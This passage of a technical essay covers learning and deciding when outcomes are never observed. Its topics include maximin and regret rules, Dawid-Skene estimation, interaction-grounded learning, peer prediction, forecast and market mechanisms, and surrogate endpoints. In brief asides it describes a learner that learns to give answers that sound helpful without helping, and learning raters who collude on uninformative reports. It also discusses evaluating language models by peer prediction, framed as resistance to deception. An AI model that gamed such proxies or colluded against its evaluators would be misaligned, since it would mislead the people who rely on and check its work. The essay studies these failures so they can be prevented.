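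Let p be the probability of backing A. The funder's average payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a straight line in q, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. At q = 0.15 the payoff is 0.85 − 0.7p, and at q = 0.60 it is 0.4 + 0.2p. The first falls as p rises and the second increases, so the smaller of the two is highest where they meet:

0.85 − 0.7p = 0.4 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.5 and a payoff of 0.5.

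For minimax regret, the funder first works out its shortfall. At q = 0.15 the best action is B, which pays 0.85, so the shortfall is 0.7p. At q = 0.60 the best action is A, which pays 0.60, so the shortfall is 0.2(1 − p). The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

0.7p = 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/9, or about 0.22, and a shortfall of about 0.156.

| Choice | Payoff if q = 0.15 | Payoff if q = 0.60 | Largest shortfall |
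|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Always B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Maximin (A half the time) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Minimax regret (A 22% of the time) | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.156 |

More readings will not reduce the 0.156. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so any learner chooses A as often, on average, in one case as in the other, and its ordinary regret is at least 0.156 per round in one of them.

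The rules agree when the whole range lies on one side of 1/2. If the range for q is 0.15 to 0.45, B is better at every value in it. Always backing B then has no shortfall, and its worst payoff, 0.55, is higher than that of any other mixture.

### What caution costs

A learner can meet Rustichini's benchmark exactly and still earn much less than the best action would. A funder that tosses a coin when 56 per cent of readings favour A has an expected Rustichini regret of zero, but if q is 0.15, it earns 0.35 less per round than it would by always backing B.

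The benchmark also falls as the signals get worse. If 44 per cent of readings favour A, the benchmark is 0.60, and a funder that chooses by tossing a coin has a regret of 0.10. If the funder stops using its indicator altogether, the benchmark drops to 0.5 and its regret to zero, even though the funder succeeds as often as before. Low Rustichini regret is therefore no evidence that a learner has good signals.

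Critics of maximin object that it can give up a lot to avoid a very small loss. Suppose the funder narrows the range for q to between 0.15 and 0.51. Under maximin, the funder still tosses a coin. Compared with always backing B, this gains 0.01 if q is 0.51 and loses 0.35 if q is 0.15. Under minimax regret, the funder backs A only about 3 per cent of the time, and the largest shortfall is 0.02. Defenders of maximin can reply that some organisations need a guaranteed minimum more than a good average, such as a relief agency that has promised to reach at least half the households in a district.

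Minimax regret has a different weakness. A funder who follows it may choose differently because of an option they never use. Suppose a third programme, C, would succeed in 64 per cent of rounds if q is 0.60 and in none if q is 0.15, with its success rate rising steadily in between. Under minimax regret, the funder never backs C, but adding it raises the probability of backing A from 22 to 27 per cent. This is because C raises the best possible payoff at q = 0.60 from 0.60 to 0.64, which increases the funder's shortfall there. People who care about missed opportunities may accept this, since C is one of them, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who thinks the choice between A and B should depend only on A and B.

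Both rules depend on the range. A funder that believes the indicator favours A in at most 50 per cent of state-2 rounds has no guarantee if the true rate is 55 per cent. Widening the range protects against this but makes the funder more cautious, and the funder can't determine from the readings how wide the range should be.

### Priors that the readings cannot correct

A Bayesian funder would put a probability on each possible link between indicator and success and choose the programme with the higher expected payoff. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two links are possible. When 56 per cent of readings favour A, q is 0.60 under the first link and 0.15 under the second.

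Here, people who start with different opinions don't come to agree, because evidence doesn't eventually overwhelm the prior in the way Bayesians often describe. Suppose two funders both start out regarding every value of q as equally likely. One thinks the first link is nine times as likely as the second, and the other thinks the two links are equally likely.

Under the first link, the share of readings for A could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and under the second anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The second interval is narrower, so a share near 0.56 is 1.5 times as probable under the second link. As the readings settle at 0.56, both funders shift their odds toward the second link by that factor. After that, more readings barely change the odds, because both links fit them equally well.

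| | First funder | Second funder |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the first link at the start | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after very many readings | 6 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Expected q | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Programme backed | A | B |

The two funders can share a million readings and still back different programmes. If q is really 0.15, the first funder never sees anything to suggest that its prior was wrong. Even the shift by a factor of 1.5 depends on what they assumed about q.

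A Bayesian can reply that the funder has to judge the links somehow. After all these readings, A is the better choice only if the first link is more than 3.5 times as likely as the second. A funder with experience of similar indicators may be able to judge that with some confidence, even without exact probabilities. At odds of exactly 3.5 to 1, A and B tie, so every mixture of them is optimal, including the maximin and minimax-regret mixtures. At any other odds, a Bayesian would regard both of those mixtures as wasteful.

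A funder with a prior can also calculate the value of finding out more. The second funder expects 0.67 per round from always backing B. If it could learn which link is true, it would back A under the first link and B under the second, and expect 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.75. Under its prior, learning the link is therefore worth 0.08 per round. The first funder would calculate a different value, but a worst-case rule alone gives no expected value.

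Some theorists combine the two approaches by giving each possible link a weight and minimising the largest weighted shortfall. If the funder gives the case q = 0.60 half the weight of the case q = 0.15, it backs A with the probability p that solves 0.7p = 0.1(1 − p), which is one time in eight. These theorists propose adjusting the weights according to how well each possible link predicts the observations. This helps when the predictions differ, but both cases here predict 56 per cent, so their relative weights never change.

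### Learning with sets of probabilities

Other researchers replace the single prior with a set of probability distributions. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a *credal set* when it is closed and convex. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) builds a bandit problem from this idea. Each option has a fixed credal set that the learner doesn't know. When the learner picks an option, an adversary chooses any distribution from that option's set, and the outcome is drawn from that distribution. Regret compares the learner's results with the highest worst-case value among the options.

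Suppose one option has a success rate that the adversary can set anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and another always succeeds half the time. Their worst-case values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the learner's regret is measured against 0.5. If the adversary chooses 0.7 in every round, a learner that stays with the second option still has no regret, although the first would have averaged 0.2 more successes per round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which generalises ordinary bandits along these lines, also describes this target as easier than the best hypothesis in hindsight. The task is harder in another way, because the learner doesn't know at the start which set the adversary chooses from and has to learn it.

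Kosoy gives an algorithm with a regret bound for certain classes of problem, loosely similar to those in which rewards depend linearly on a few unknown numbers. These results show that a learner can find an option with a good worst case without starting from a single prior. But the learner in Kosoy's model observes the reward as part of each outcome, which the funder never does.

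## Inferring the outcome from several proxies

The funder could not work out from one indicator's readings how often that indicator was wrong, but comparing several indicators can show this. If they all respond to the same hidden state, two accurate ones will agree often, while two poor ones will agree little more often than coin tosses would. With three or more, the funder can calculate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, without ever seeing a success. The calculation requires *conditional independence*, meaning that once the state is fixed, an error in one indicator does not change the chance of an error in another.

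### Field visits, a survey and a phone poll

Suppose that field visits, a household survey and a phone poll each favour either A or B in every round. In both states, the field visits are right 90 per cent of the time, the survey 80 per cent and the poll 70 per cent. The funder knows none of these figures.

A reading counts as 1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B, so the product of two readings is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. An indicator's *edge* is the share of rounds in which it is right minus the share in which it is wrong. The edges here are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two indicators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the average product of their readings equals the product of their edges.

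| Pair | Rounds in which they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Field visits and survey | 74% | 0.48 |
| Field visits and poll | 66% | 0.32 |
| Survey and poll | 62% | 0.24 |

The funder can see the whole of this table. To find the edge of the field visits, it multiplies the two averages that involve them and divides by the one that doesn't:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The edges of the survey and the poll cancel, leaving 0.8 squared. An edge of 0.8 means the field visits are right 90 per cent of the time. If 58 per cent of them favour A, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.58, so q is 0.60 and the funder should back A.

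Two indicators would not be enough to determine how accurate each one is. If they agree in 74 per cent of rounds, one could be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, or each could be right about 85 per cent of the time.

The estimates are noisier than if the funder saw the outcome. After 1,000 rounds, its estimate for the field visits is typically off by about 2.5 percentage points, and it needs about seven times as many rounds to match the precision of direct observation. The estimates are much noisier when the indicators are weak. If the indicators are right 60, 55 and 55 per cent of the time, the average products are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and the estimate of each still has a standard error of 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

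The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. If the three indicators were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, they would agree exactly as often as before. The same 58 per cent of field visits would then imply that q is 0.40, so the funder should back B. More rounds cannot show which root is correct, because reversing every indicator and swapping the two states leaves the distribution of the readings unchanged.

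To settle this, the funder has to make an assumption, such as that most of its indicators are right more often than chance. The signs of the average products show which indicators tend to agree. If the poll were right only 30 per cent of the time, its average products with the other two would be −0.32 and −0.24, and the funder would conclude that the poll should be reversed.

### Dawid and Skene's model

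Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where several clinicians may record different answers to the same question and the true answer may not be available. The method allows more than two possible answers and gives each clinician a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each recorded answer given each true answer.

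Dawid and Skene fit the model with the EM algorithm (expectation–maximisation), which alternates between two steps:

1. Take the current error rates as correct and calculate the probability of each possible true answer in each case.
2. Take those probabilities as correct and re-estimate each observer's error rates and the share of cases with each true answer.

Suppose the funder starts by guessing that all three indicators are right 70 per cent of the time and that the states are equally common. If two indicators favour A and one favours B, the probability of state 1 is 0.70. If all three favour A, it is 0.93. The funder then re-estimates each indicator's accuracy by averaging the probability that it was right over all rounds. If the states are in fact equally common, the new estimates are 77, 76 and 72 per cent. Estimates rise more for indicators that agree with the majority more often,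 which gives those indicators more weight in the next pass. After four passes the estimates are 86, 82 and 71 per cent, and further passes move them toward 90, 80 and 70. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as slow but sure. Toloka's `crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene`, which combines crowd workers' answers, uses the same two steps.

The fitted model also replaces majority voting. If field visits favour A while the survey and the poll favour B, the odds on state 1 are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 0.96 to 1, so one good indicator almost balances two weaker ones.

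Three indicators are generally enough when error rates can differ between states, because they provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With two states, each indicator has two unknown error rates, so three indicators and q make seven unknowns. Three indicators can produce eight patterns of readings, and since the shares of those patterns must add up to 1, seven of the shares are independent. Two indicators provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

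Counting equations and unknowns doesn't prove that the solution is unique. In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem about three-way tables that gives a sufficient condition. Each indicator has a distribution of readings for every state, and its k is the largest number such that any k of these distributions are linearly independent. If the three values of k add up to at least 2R + 2, where R is the number of states, the data determine all the error rates, but not which state is which. With two states the sum must be 6, and no k can exceed 2, so each k must be 2. This means that every indicator, including the third, must have different distributions in the two states.

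Later researchers found *moment methods*, which calculate the answer directly from average products of two and three readings. For two states the calculation is short. Score each reading 1 for A and 0 for B, and subtract that indicator's average. Let d be the rate at which an indicator favours A in state 1 minus its rate in state 2. The average product for two indicators is then q(1 − q) times their two values of d. For three indicators it is

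q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) × d₁d₂d₃.

If every d is positive, the sign of this number shows which programme is better. The number is negative when q is above one half and positive when q is below.

One indicator could not distinguish a q of 0.60 from a q of 0.15 when 56 per cent of its readings favoured A. If we add two independent indicators that each favour A in 80 per cent of state-1 rounds and 20 per cent of state-2 rounds, the triple average is −0.010 when q is 0.60 and 0.013 when q is 0.15. After 1,000 rounds, either figure would be roughly three or four standard errors from zero.

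### When two indicators share errors

Now suppose that the survey team interviews many of the households that the field visitors saw. Each indicator is as accurate as before, but the field visits and the survey are now both wrong in 7.5 per cent of rounds instead of 2 per cent. They agree 85 per cent of the time, and their average product rises from 0.48 to 0.70. A funder that still assumes independence gets the following results:

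| Indicator | True accuracy | Calculation | Inferred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field visits | 90% | 0.70 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.93 | 98% |
| Survey | 80% | 0.70 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.53 | 86% |
| Poll | 70% | 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.70 = 0.11 | 67% |

The funder takes the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it rates the poll, the only indicator whose errors are independent, as less accurate. It also becomes far too confident. When the field visits and the survey agree with each other but not with the poll, the funder calculates odds of about 180 to 1 that they are right (if the states are equally common), while the true odds are 4.4 to 1.

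Three indicators can't reveal this mistake if the funder allows different error rates in each state, because seven unknowns use up all seven numbers. A fourth indicator leaves something over for a check. Suppose the funder adds local press reports, which are right 75 per cent of the time and err independently of the rest. Their average products with the field visits, the survey and the poll are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If every error were independent, each way of splitting the four indicators into two pairs would give the same result, since each calculation multiplies the same four edges:

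- Field visits with survey, and poll with press: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.140
- Field visits with poll, and survey with press: 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096
- Field visits with press, and survey with poll: 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096

The mismatch shows that some errors are not independent. It doesn't show whether the field visits share errors with the survey or the poll shares them with the press, because both pairs appear in the result that differs from the others. A fifth independent indicator can distinguish these two explanations. The funder repeats the check with the new indicator in place of the survey, and if the results now match, the poll and the press don't share errors.

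Some shared errors pass every such check. Suppose all the indicators respond to publicity instead of success. Publicity favours A in 60 per cent of rounds, but A would work in only 40 per cent, all of them rounds in which publicity favours it. Given the publicity, the indicators err independently, so the three results match however many indicators the funder adds. The funder concludes that the field visits are right 90 per cent of the time, when they are right about success only 74 per cent of the time. It also concludes that q is 0.60, so it backs A and loses 0.2 per round. Both estimates are correct for publicity, but the funder cares about success. Human judges who all miss the same thing cause the same problem. To detect it, the funder needs audits or an indicator that responds to success independently of publicity.

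### Learning from reactions of unknown meaning

Similar reasoning can apply when a learner has a single, complicated signal. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) considers a prosthetic arm that has to adapt to its user's control signals. In each round the learner sees a *context*, such as a pattern of brain activity, and takes an action. It then observes feedback, such as further brain activity, without knowing which patterns mean success. The hidden reward is 1 or 0.

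The learner tries to find two things together: a *policy*, which chooses an action for each context, and a *decoder*, which translates feedback into an estimated reward. It can't simply maximise the decoded reward, because a decoder that reported success every time would then be perfect. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the decoded reward of the policy minus the decoded reward of random actions. Let V be the policy's true success rate and V₀ that of random actions. Let h be the share of successes that the decoder counts as successes, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes. The difference then equals

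(V − V₀) × (h − f).

Suppose there are ten actions and only one is right in each context, so V₀ is 0.1. If h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.49. For any fixed decoder with h above f, better policies get higher scores, even though the learner never observes V.

This formula needs three assumptions. First, the feedback must carry information about the reward. Second, given the reward, the feedback must not depend on the context or the action, so that h and f are the same for every policy. Third, random actions must usually fail.

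Independence rules out the mistake of treating a sign of the action as a sign of success. Suppose that action 3 makes a noise that shows up in the feedback. A decoder that counts this noise as success, paired with a policy that always takes action 3, scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder gets the same score, although always taking action 3 is right only 10 per cent of the time.

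The assumption about random actions deals with the ambiguity of sign. With ten actions, a policy that always fails, paired with a decoder that reverses the meaning of every reaction, scores (0 − 0.1) × (0 − 1) = 0.1, while the correct pair scores 0.9. With two actions, random choice succeeds half the time and both pairs score 0.5. Xie and colleagues confirm that their condition can never hold for two actions, so a funder with two programmes would need some other way to tell approval from disapproval.

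The algorithm, E2G, starts by choosing actions at random until it has enough data to find the right direction. It then alternates between one random action and a run of rounds using the best policy found so far, and these runs get longer over time. If the assumptions hold, total regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the regret from the first phase. Hard problems in partial monitoring have the same rate. Regret is larger when the decoder separates successes from failures less clearly.

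In the experiments, the context was an image of a handwritten digit and the action was a guess at which digit it showed. The feedback was an image of a one after a correct guess and of a zero after a wrong one. Over 16 trials with 60,000 examples each, the average accuracies were:

| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | the right answer | 90.62% |
| Contextual bandit | whether its guess was right | 85.58% |
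| Interaction-grounded learning | an image of unknown meaning | 82.21% |

This is a favourable test because the simulator satisfies the independence assumption exactly and the two kinds of feedback look quite different. Xie and colleagues note that sorting the images into two groups could also solve this task.

Sorting fails by design in a set of ten tasks. In task 7, a correct guess produces a seven and a wrong guess produces any other digit, and the other tasks do the same with their own digits. If the learner guesses at random, it sees every digit equally often in all ten tasks, so the feedback alone can't show which digit means success. The learner has to find which digit becomes more common when its actions fit the contexts.

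Real feedback may violate the independence assumption. Xie and colleagues say the assumption may be reasonable for a smart speaker that learns how its user expresses approval, but not for brain signals, because successive readings resemble each other. Neuroscientists often remove such patterns statistically before analysing the data. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows the feedback to depend on the action as well as the reward, but still not on the context. This would cover the case of the action that makes a noise.

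*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original assumption but builds it into the choice of decoder. The objective uses *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the feedback still reveals about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. The paper reports better results than the earlier algorithm in several simulated settings. But a decoder that fits the assumption can still recover the wrong thing. For example, if a user reacts to whether an answer sounds helpful, the learner will learn to give answers that sound helpful, even when they don't help.

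### Paying people for reports that nobody can check

When people supply the readings, their errors may depend on what they gain from what they report. *Peer prediction* pays each rater according to how their reports compare with those of other raters. The aim is to make honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest.

Suppose two raters each judge whether a programme worked. Both see "good" in 50 per cent of cases and both see "bad" in 30 per cent. Each of the two possible disagreements occurs in 10 per cent. The simplest rule pays 1 whenever their reports match. The *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced, also subtracts 1 if a rater's report matches what the other rater said about the previous case. The table shows the average payment to each rater:

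| What the raters do | Pay for matching | Correlated Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they see | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite | 0.20 | −0.28 |

Under the simple rule, raters earn most in an *uninformative equilibrium*, where they all ignore the programme and always say "good". Correlated Agreement removes the reward for this, because reports that never change match the previous case as often as the current one. Honest raters agree about the same case 80 per cent of the time but match across different cases only 52 per cent of the time, and they earn the difference.

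The simple rule can also penalise honest reports of surprising observations. Suppose both raters see "good" in 80 per cent of cases, both see "bad" in 5 per cent, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs in 7.5 per cent. When one rater sees "bad", the other has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing it too, so reporting "good" earns more. Correlated Agreement subtracts the chance of matching an unrelated report, which is 12.5 per cent for "bad" and 87.5 per cent for "good". A rater who sees "bad" then earns 0.275 on average for reporting it and −0.275 for reporting "good".

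Mechanisms like this are called *multi-task* because they need reports on several similar cases. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) reports that Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium under Correlated Agreement and pays more than any other equilibrium, except the one in which both raters reverse every answer. No mechanism can distinguish those two equilibria without further information, such as which answer is more common. The proof assumes that raters are rational Bayesians who apply the same strategy to every case.

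### Raters who learn from their payments

Feng and colleagues instead study raters who adjust their strategies in response to past payments. They prove that for every mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, some pair of raters who both use no-regret learning will never settle on honest reporting, or even on consistently reversing their reports.

For example, suppose two raters under Correlated Agreement both report "good, bad, good, bad" in step, whatever they see. Their reports always match on the current case, and neither rater's report ever matches the other's report on the previous case, so each earns 1 per round, compared with 0.28 for honest reporting. If one rater switched to honest reporting, that rater's average pay would fall to zero. Both raters therefore have very low regret, even though their reports contain no information. In Feng and colleagues'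 proof, the raters can likewise agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their observations.

They also prove a positive result for raters who choose among four strategies (honesty, reversal, always "good" and always "bad") by a fixed rule that depends only on how much each strategy would have earned so far. Exponential weights with a constant η is one such rule. If the two raters' observations are positively correlated and each rater randomises independently, under Correlated Agreement they eventually both settle on honesty or both settle on reversal, with probability 1.

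This is because the total earnings of "always good" and "always bad" stay in the range from −1 to 1. Each loses in a later round what it gained in an earlier one. The total for honesty can grow, and once it is high for both raters, each rater's honesty makes honesty more profitable for the other.

The theorem also requires the probability of choosing any other strategy to shrink fast enough as one strategy's lead grows. Feng and colleagues added this condition in a revision after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the NeurIPS 2022 version. Their simulations ran each learning rule 400 times for 800 rounds, but they don't test the theorem because the code generated observations that violate the theorem's assumption about correlation.

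So a funder can't rely on raters having low regret. It has to prevent them from coordinating and know something about how they learn.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasters face the same difficulty when the answer to a question will never be known, or won't be known for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and rewarding each forecaster for predicting another group's median forecast.

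Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers may agree without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, the only equilibrium is for all three to do it. A forecaster who is scored on matching another group also has a reason to leave out private information, because the other group may not have it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 people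 has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent.

They tested the method on ten questions with answers that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 online participants, whom they had assigned at random to three groups:

- 423 people competed for prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes.
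- 428 people competed for prizes for closeness to the forecasts of an expert panel.
- 433 people could win only a random draw.

The panel had 17 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. Lower figures in the results below mean smaller errors. The first measure uses each person's median forecast, and the second uses their full range of forecasts.

| Group | Median error, first measure | Median error, second measure |
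|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, the difference between the two scored groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On the second, people scored against outcomes did better (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly outperformed the random-draw group on both measures.

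This preprint shows that people will work toward accuracy when their reward depends on a good panel. It is weaker evidence about unanswerable questions, because the superforecasters in the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, and an unanswerable question can't have such a prize. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues consider the resulting recommendations sound in hindsight, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the country did not adopt.

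### Markets that settle on their own final price

In a prediction market, traders normally earn money when their predictions match the eventual outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that never needs an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and each of the others earns

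r ln(p / p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)),

where p is their forecast, p₀ the one before it and r the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 50 to 70 per cent gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80 per cent and loses 0.17 if it is 40 per cent. If nobody ever changes the forecast, everyone who depends on this formula earns zero.

The final forecast is used in place of the truth because the final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts. An early forecaster might therefore exaggerate to pull the final forecast in a profitable direction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence shrinks geometrically as more independent pieces of information arrive. If each later forecaster has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, their bound shows that 45 such signals are enough to limit the influence of a false report to one percentage point. If the signals are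 right 60 per cent of the time, 149 are enough.

With enough later signals, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior and have signals that are independent given the outcome. If a misleading news story has influenced all the signals, the final forecast can contain the same error as the early ones, and the market will reward forecasters for making that error.

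The experimental evidence comes from simpler markets that settle on their own closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that people will trade on the question as asked because it is the only thing they can all expect each other to notice. They found that trading could be very similar in these markets and in otherwise identical ones that settled on real events, but they had only six participants and describe the study as too small for statistical inference. A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, found the average accuracy of the two kinds of market practically equivalent.

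*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is more sceptical, because an asset in such a market has no underlying value and its price could be a bubble. It also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75 per cent of the results correctly. The organisers paid out on final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show how people behave when they know that payouts depend only on the price.

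*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates language models with peer prediction, on the principle that truthful and informative answers help to predict other answers. It reports that the method is effective and resists deception. The principle is less reliable if the models make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same text. *Evidence Markets* (2026) considers participants who both trade on a question and check the evidence others submit. It notes that the guarantees of peer prediction don't directly apply to them. Such participants may profit from a price that their own verdicts on the evidence help to set.

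## Carrying over a proxy that was validated on other cases

A funder whose indicators might all respond to publicity instead of success needs outside evidence, which usually comes from other people's records. If someone has measured both the proxy and the target outcome in another region or an earlier decade, the funder can use those records to estimate how the two are related and apply the estimate to its own cases.

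Suppose the funder wants people to be in steady work ten years from now, and it must decide this year whether to expand a job-training programme. In a randomised trial, 70 per cent of participants have a job after six months, compared with 50 per cent of the control group. In an old survey that followed other jobseekers for ten years, 60 per cent of those with a job at six months were in steady work at the end, compared with 20 per cent of those without one. The funder therefore predicts that 48 per cent of participants (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 40 per cent of the control group (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) will be in steady work after ten years, a gain of 8 percentage points.

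### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to many proxies at once. The analyst uses the old records to predict the target outcome from all the proxies and from background facts such as age and past earnings. The analyst then computes this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the trial and compares the averages of the treated and control groups.

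The method needs three assumptions. The trial must give a fair comparison, which randomisation ensures. The other two concern the link:

- *Surrogacy* is a criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Once the proxies and background facts are known, the treatment must provide no further information about the outcome. In the example, a participant with a job at six months must have the same 60 per cent chance of steady work as a non-participant with a job.
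- *Comparability* means that people with the same proxies and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both settings. Every combination that occurs in the trial must also be possible in the old records.

Either assumption can fail badly. If the programme rushes people into jobs that don't last, only 45 per cent of participants with a job at six months might be in steady work later. The overall rate for participants is then 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.375, which is 2.5 percentage points below the control group. If instead the economy has changed, and the ten-year rates in both groups are now 45 per cent for people with a job at six months and 40 per cent for people without one, the programme gains 1 point instead of 8.

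The funder cannot detect either problem from its two data sets, because nobody in the trial has a ten-year outcome yet and the survey doesn't record who received the treatment. Athey and colleagues prove that, with data of this kind, the conditions of fair comparison, surrogacy and comparability have no testable implications, even together.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. Suppose that

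outcome = 0.5 × surrogate − 0.4 × treatment,

and that the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.3. The improvement in the surrogate adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the outcome, but the treatment also takes away 0.4 directly, so the outcome falls by 0.25. In records of untreated people, each extra unit of the surrogate goes with an extra half unit of the outcome, so an analyst who relied on them would predict a gain of 0.15.

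Chen, Geng and Jia named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). VanderWeele showed in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013) that it can arise only if at least one of three conditions holds, one of which is a harmful direct effect, as in the formula above.

Confounding is another problem. Suppose that people with a lot of free time watch more television on a streaming service and also keep their subscriptions longer, but that extra viewing itself makes people tire of the service. In the records, each extra hour of viewing a day might be associated with a subscription half a month longer, even though it shortens the subscription by half a month. A change that adds 0.3 hours a day would then appear to lengthen subscriptions by 0.15 months when it actually shortens them by that much. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation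 and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can break Prentice's criterion even when the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate.

The remaining possibility is that the treatment improves the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose half the participants are like this, and the treatment raises their score by 1. In the other half, each extra point improves the outcome by one unit, but the treatment lowers their score by 0.4. The average score rises by 0.3, and an extra point improves the outcome by 0.5 on average, yet the average outcome falls by 0.2.

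*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents VanderWeele's three possibilities as questions to ask before trusting a surrogate, and describes the answers as a subjective assessment.

A funder that only needs to know whether a programme helps can manage with less than Prentice's criterion. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox:

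1. Higher readings go with better outcomes in both groups.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of readings upwards, or at least never downwards.
3. At any given reading, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

These conditions are enough to show that the treated group does at least as well as the untreated group. If treated people had the outcomes that untreated people have at the same reading, condition 3 means their results would be no better than they actually are. If their readings were then lowered to the untreated group's level, conditions 1 and 2 mean their results still would not improve. They would now have the untreated group's outcomes, so their actual outcomes must be at least as good. The treatment may have benefits that the surrogate doesn't reflect, but any harms the surrogate doesn't reflect must not outweigh those benefits at any reading. The trial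 can test condition 2, but testing condition 3 requires outcomes for treated people.

### Heart drugs and cancer drugs

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their heartbeat is often irregular. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how regulators approved a drug because it suppressed these irregular rhythms, but later trials found that it raised the risk of cardiac death.

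The decisive evidence came from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested encainide and flecainide. Investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients chosen because their surrogate had improved. The usual explanation is that the drugs could directly trigger fatal rhythms.

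Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad reviewed 54 FDA approvals of cancer drugs from 2008 to 2012, of which 36 relied on a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage or the time until the disease progressed. By 2015, randomised trials had shown longer survival for 5 of the 36 and no improvement for 18. Some of the 18 may still extend survival, because a trial can miss a real benefit if control patients switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses. For the other 13, the effect on survival was still unknown. Like the funder, doctors who prescribed one of those 13 knew that the proxy had improved but could not check whether the outcome had.

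### Testing the index by hiding the answer

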